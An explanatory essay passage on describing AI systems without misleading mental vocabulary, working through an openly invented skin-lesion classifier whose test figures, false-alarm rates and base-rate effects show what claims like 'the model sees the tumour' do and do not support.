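If the probabilities are 0.06 and 0.03, A is log 2, or about 0.69. An abstract counted as human-like if even one of its sentences scored above zero. Among 158,847 computer science papers, the share of abstracts that counted rose from 34% in January 2023 to 40% in December 2024. For papers about language models, it rose from just over 40% to 48%. The measure can't detect whether a paper defines its terms, but the figures suggest that many readers meet human-like wording in abstracts, where there is little room for definitions.

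Ibrahim and Cheng want researchers to explore other approaches alongside human comparisons, which they credit with useful ideas such as prompting a model to reason step by step.

The three policies conflict less in practice than they seem to. McDermott's renaming test is a good check on a word before publication. If the word passes, the intentional stance gives researchers a reason to keep it, because it helps predict something. Shanahan's approach requires them to state how far that prediction holds. To answer Lipton and Steinhardt's objection, researchers should state these limits next to the claim and make sure the claim is still useful without the mental word.

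### Rewriting "the model sees the tumour"

Suppose a network called L2 labels photographs of skin lesions as malignant or benign, and its developers write, "The model sees the tumour." The figures below are invented. The table adds one kind of information at a time.

| Added information | Wording | What a reader can predict |
|---|---|---|
| None | "The model sees the tumour." | Whatever "sees" suggests: that L2 would notice the tumour in other photographs, could point to it and would ignore irrelevant objects. Any of this could be false. |
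| Model and task | "L2, a convolutional network, labels close-up photographs of single skin lesions as malignant or benign. It labelled this one malignant." | L2 will give one of two labels to any photograph, even one of a shoe, and won't mark where a tumour is. |
| Images | "We tested it on new patients from the two clinics that supplied its training pictures. It labelled 90 of 100 malignant lesions and 180 of 900 benign ones malignant." | At these clinics, L2 will miss about one malignant lesion in ten. About one in three of its "malignant" labels will be right. |
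| Comparison group | "Twelve dermatologists who saw only the same photographs labelled, on average, 86 of the malignant lesions and 135 of the benign ones malignant." | L2 will raise more false alarms than dermatologists who work from photographs alone. |
| Evidence | "When we replaced the malignant lesions with clear skin, L2 labelled 12 of those 100 photographs malignant." | L2's answer will usually depend on the lesion, but sometimes on something else. |
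| Known failures | "Adding a ruler to the benign photographs raised the false alarms from 180 to 315. At a third clinic, L2 detected 78 of 100 malignant lesions. We have not tested photographs taken with phones." | False alarms will be more common where staff place a ruler beside the lesion. L2 may miss more cancers at a new clinic. Its accuracy on phone pictures is unknown. |

The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* describes a network, reported in 2018, that was more likely to label a skin lesion malignant if the picture contained a ruler. Rulers often appeared in the training pictures of malignant lesions but not in those of benign ones. A person told that this network "sees the tumour" would have no reason to keep rulers out of the pictures they give it.

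Stating the mix of test images matters because, as with the gun alerts, false alarms can far outnumber correct ones when the target is rare. Suppose a company puts L2 in an app where only one photograph in 100 shows a malignant lesion, and L2 labels malignant and benign lesions correctly at the same rates as in the test. Out of 1,000 photographs, it will label nine of the ten malignant lesions correctly and raise 198 false alarms. Only nine of its 207 "malignant" labels, about 4%, will then be right, compared with one in three in the test.

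It would be fair to say that L2 missed about as many cancers as dermatologists who saw only the photographs. With just 100 malignant lesions, L2's lead of 90 to 86 could easily be due to chance. The dermatologists also couldn't examine the patients or ask whether a mole had changed, as they would in a clinic. Saying that L2 is as good as a dermatologist would therefore be the same kind of claim that Lipton and Steinhardt criticised.

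Bender and Inie would also want a sentence about who uses L2 and for what. When L2 misses a cancer, the patient waits longer if nurses are using it to decide which patients a dermatologist should see first, but the cancer could go untreated if patients are using it to decide whether to see a doctor at all.

The short description is adequate when readers already know the rest or won't base any decision on it. Two engineers who have studied the test results can say that the new version "sees the tumour in photograph 17", because both know this means the label changed to "malignant". The phrase is inadequate in an abstract, a press release or a sales brochure, because readers may then use L2 on different patients.

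A patient needs to know what the label means, but doesn't need the whole table. At one of the two clinics, a nurse could say, "The software flagged this photograph for a doctor to check. About one in three photographs it flags here turns out to show cancer." This is longer than "the model sees the tumour", but it fits in an appointment and gives the patient a realistic idea of the chance of cancer.
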